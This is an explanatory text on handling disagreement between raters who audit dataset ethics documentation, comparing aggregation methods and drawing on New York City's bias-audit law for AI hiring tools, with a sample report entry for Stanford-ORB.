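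A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that their system had mistaken some descriptions of the people in the data for descriptions of the people who collected it. In ES-Trace, the automatic checks affected none of the 230 combinations that people also scored, yet the model and the people differed on roughly a quarter of them. So a person needs to read a sample of quotations, without seeing the scores, and decide what each one supports. The auditor can also delete the quoted sentence and run the model again. If the score stays the same and no other passage justifies it, the quotation was not the reason for the score.

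## Deciding what to report when raters still disagree

Clear wording and training reduce disagreement, but careful raters will still disagree about some documents. The auditor should first let raters correct plain errors, such as overlooking an appendix. If they still disagree, the auditor has to decide whether to combine their scores into one result or publish them separately.

### One split under seven methods

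Suppose three raters score a dataset's ethics documentation as full, partial and none, as the Stanford-ORB raters probably did.

| Method | Result | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None of the scores wins | Protection against one eccentric rater | The minority's reasons |
| Mean or median | Partial | A score for every dataset | The distance between raters |
| Lowest score | None | A predictable rule | Credit that other raters gave |
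| Adjudicator | The adjudicator's choice | One person who can explain the score | The dispute, unless the auditor publishes it |
| Forced consensus | Any of the three | Evidence that raters share in discussion | Independent judgments |
| Published spread | Full, partial, none | Every verdict | A simple ranking |
| Questions and recommendations | No score | Practical help for creators | Comparison between datasets |

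If three raters score an item 2, 1 and 0, the mean and median are both 1. They would also be 1 if all three raters had chosen 1 (partial), so neither figure shows whether the raters agreed.

Voting on each threshold separately would at least produce a score. Two of the three raters gave some credit and only one gave full credit, so the score is partial credit. With an odd number of raters, this procedure always gives the median, so it has the same fault as the median.

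Majority voting works best when a question has a right answer. If three raters each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But suppose competent raters are evenly split on whether low-risk datasets need further ethics discussion. Two randomly chosen panels of three would then reach the same verdict only half the time, no more often than two individual raters would.

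*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses the lowest-score rule for ambiguous cases. Two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores and were within one level on 29. Most disagreements were about controls that the documentation described but no inspectable file implemented. The paper takes the small gaps as evidence that the assessors didn't read the rubric in systematically different ways, but a consistent disagreement about whether a written policy counts could also produce one-level gaps.

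The cautious rule makes sense in security, where credit for a missing control could leave a system exposed. But it also means that larger panels tend to give lower ethics scores. If 20% of raters would give a document "none", the chance of at least one "none" is 20% with one rater and 49% with three.

An adjudicator can apply one standard to every disputed case. Whoever wrote the Toronto reference comment would have given Stanford-ORB "none", but another adjudicator might well have chosen differently. The auditor therefore needs to choose the standard before appointing the adjudicator. The auditor should also send the adjudicator a few undisputed cases, because raters sometimes agree on a mistake.

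Forcing raters to agree on one score is the hardest method to defend, because the most persistent rater may win and readers will see a unanimous verdict. In the Toronto disagreement reviews, raters could keep their original scores.

### What disagreement can reveal

Researchers who label data for machine learning have argued about this for years. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticised the assumption that every example has one correct label. They had asked crowdworkers which medical relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed between two terms. Instead of keeping only the most popular answer, they kept all of them and looked for patterns:

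- A worker who disagrees with the others on nearly every sentence may be careless.
- A sentence that divides usually reliable workers is probably ambiguous.
- Two labels that workers keep confusing may need better definitions.

An auditor can look for the same patterns among raters, documents and criteria only if the same raters have scored many documents. The auditor can't tell from one split verdict whether the raters, the document or the criterion caused the disagreement.

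Later research supports keeping the individual answers. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that people still disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another even when more people answered and when they had more context. In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran trained models to predict each annotator's label separately. On seven classification tasks, these models matched or outperformed models trained on majority labels.

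One dataset creator told Zhao and colleagues that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective tasks. But academic reviewers may ask for an agreement statistic and treat a low one as a sign of poor data, even when the creators wanted a range of views.

*CUAAudit* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI models that judge whether other AI systems have completed tasks on a computer. It interprets low agreement as a sign that success is hard to see, that several readings are plausible, or that the auditing models make different assumptions. A low kappa doesn't show which of these is the cause, and the remedies would differ. Better evidence helps when success is hard to see, while clearer criteria help in the other two cases.

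Three raters are also too few to show how raters in general are divided. If raters in general were split equally among full, partial and none, a panel of three would produce all three scores only 22% of the time and would be unanimous 11% of the time. The auditor should therefore present a split as the judgments of three particular people, not as evidence that a third of experts consider the documentation excellent.

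### Whether raters need to agree at all

In their first paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that requiring agreement means requiring raters to have the same kinds and levels of expertise, and that disagreements could instead prompt a deeper assessment. They propose questions and recommendations instead of ratings, to encourage "collaboration instead of dissonance".

For Stanford-ORB, the raters' different views could lead to these questions for the creators:

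- Did you reject any method or setting on ethical grounds?
- What could you do to make the deepfakes you warn about less likely?
- You describe the objects as harmless. Does that also hold for passers-by who might appear in the chrome ball's reflections?

The creators could answer all of these questions without knowing which rater was right. A reader choosing between two datasets would learn less from the questions, because creators who received ten might have documented more than creators who received two.

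In their second paper, however, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that reviews of documentation "should advise the acceptance of the paper". These proposals are compatible only if they apply to different stages. Raters can disagree freely while they help authors improve a draft. But once raters' opinions can contribute to a rejection, authors need to know what the conference requires.

The case for a single verdict is strongest here. Suppose a conference assigned Stanford-ORB to one of the three raters at random. Stanford-ORB would pass two times in three if the conference required at least partial credit, and one time in three if it required full credit. Authors can reasonably object to a result that depends on which rater they are assigned.

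Averaging the scores would not make the result much fairer, because another panel might have a different average. Authors should be judged against a requirement they could have read in advance. They also need a reason they can appeal against, which an average doesn't provide. If Stanford-ORB's "partial" came from averaging, nobody could explain it the way Rater 2 could explain giving partial credit.

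A single verdict is also only as credible as whoever issues it. Financial auditors have professional training, common standards and rules on independence, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) finds that AI auditors lack harmonised metrics, quality control frameworks and certification. In a review of audits of whole AI systems, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reports that over half of the documents specified no auditor role. Most of those documents were proposals rather than accounts of completed audits, so the finding points to an immature field more than to bad practice.

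### Discretion under New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of certain automated tools used in hiring or promotion, but leaves important choices about the audits open. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

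The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched in late 2023 for evidence that 391 employers were complying with the law. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The research team checked the students' findings, wrote to the employers, and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

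The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that theirs was exempt, and others may have hidden a report too well for the students to find. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The employers also came mainly from a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

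An ethics criterion can create the same problem if creators may silently decide that it doesn't apply to their dataset.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors choose what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and don't settle whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who conduct such audits, adds governance and risk assessment to the required statistics. So two employers could both have a "bias audit" even though their auditors examined very different things.

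Auditors even calculated the main statistic differently. This statistic, the impact ratio, is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so it can't exceed 1. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no threshold. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits and found a ratio above 1 in 54% of them, generally because auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently.

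In an invented example, a tool selects 60% of applicants from a very small group, 50% from one large group and 42% from another. If the auditor uses the small group as the comparison, the last group's ratio is 42/60, or 0.70. If the auditor leaves the small group out, the ratio is 42/50, or 0.84. Whether the reported ratio falls below 0.8 therefore depends on whether the auditor includes the small group.

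Gerchick and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on applicants whose race or sex was unknown. When they assumed that all of these applicants could belong to whichever group they were examining, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The first assumption is deliberately extreme, but publishing both figures shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the assumption, which a single ratio would not show.

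### Two reviews of the same audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had checked 32 published bias audits and found one issue of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues in the same audits.

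This gap doesn't measure agreement between raters, because the Comptroller counted potential issues, and several could concern the same employer. The department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, so poor procedure may explain more of the gap than honest differences of interpretation. Still, nobody could have discovered the gap from the department's verdicts alone, without a second group of people examining the same documents.

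Consistency matters more now that the department is becoming more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new focus on algorithmic decision-making. Each violation of Local Law 144 can cost up to $1,500 a day.

### Choosing a method by purpose

The right method depends on what someone will do with the result.

| Purpose | What to report | How to handle a full, partial, none split |
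|---|---|---|
| Feedback to creators | Questions and recommendations | Send every rater's points without a score |
| Research on a field | Every verdict, plus the main finding for each rater | Keep the split and test whether it changes the finding |
| Gate to publication | A decision on a narrow, published requirement | Request a specific addition, then have a named editor decide |
| Legal compliance | An accountable official's decision, with reasons and an appeal | Settle the facts first, and clarify the rule if its meaning is in dispute |

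Researchers can often accept a good deal of disagreement between raters. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the intraclass correlation for a single rater was only 0.57. But when the same rater scored an AI and a human consultation on the same case, the AI did better in 107 of 115 comparisons. The result also held for each rater separately and when the researchers left out any one rater.

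Comparisons like these cancel out differences in strictness. An auditor who wants to know whether ethics documentation has improved could use the same approach if each rater scores datasets from every year. Differences in strictness do affect an estimate of how many datasets deserve credit. Suppose raters agree that two of 20 datasets earn credit and 14 don't, but are split over the other four. The share earning credit is 10% if the disputed datasets count as failures and 30% if they count as successes, and the auditor should publish that range.

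Unlike most examiners, a conference can often let authors repair their documentation before publication. NAACL's organisers did this in 2021 through conditional acceptance. If the raters disagree about whether a warning is specific enough, asking for another sentence takes less work than convening a panel. However, a new sentence can't repair the research itself. If the creators needed consent and never obtained it, the editor has to decide whether to accept the paper anyway.

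For legal compliance, the cause of the disagreement matters most. Officials who disagree about what an employer did can investigate further, but if they agree on the facts and disagree about what the rule means, a penalty is hard to justify. Montana's court rejected a speed limit that nobody could define for much the same reason. The agency should clarify the rule and enforce the clarified version from then on. Giving doubtful cases the lower score may be prudent in a security review, but in legal compliance it would punish employers for the agency's poor drafting.

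### A model report entry

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audit reports use a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It also recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. The example below shows how an entry for Stanford-ORB could follow that advice. It assumes that Rater 3 awarded "full", and its arrangements for replies are invented.

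| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Ethicality, standard of excellence. The raters read the paper and its appendices and found no datasheet. |
| Standard applied | Data curation rubric, first 2024 version. Documentation must go beyond ethics guidelines, policies and checklists. The rubric does not identify which ones. |
| Result | No agreed score |
| Rater 1: none | The documentation does not go beyond standard ethics statements. |
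| Rater 2: partial | The documentation identifies potential negative impacts. |
| Rater 3: full | The dataset has no identifiable risk. |
| Point in dispute | Whether a low-risk dataset needs more than a standard statement |
| Level of assurance | Three trained raters scored the documentation independently. They did not review each other's scores or contact the creators. |
| Recommendation | Describe any method rejected on ethical grounds, or explain why the question did not arise. |
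| Reply | The creators have 30 days to report factual errors or overlooked documentation. The auditor will publish their reply and the reasons for any change. |

A real entry would also quote the sentence behind each reason.

The auditor should keep the original entry online and give any corrected version its own web address and date. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers or auditors had sometimes replaced one year's bias audit with the next at the same address, which removed the earlier results from public view.

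The reply procedure should let creators correct mistakes without bargaining over the score. If they point out a paragraph that the raters missed, the raters should read it and score again. If they show that the criterion has two reasonable readings, the auditor should choose one and rescore every dataset that choice affects, so that the creators who complained aren't the only ones who benefit.
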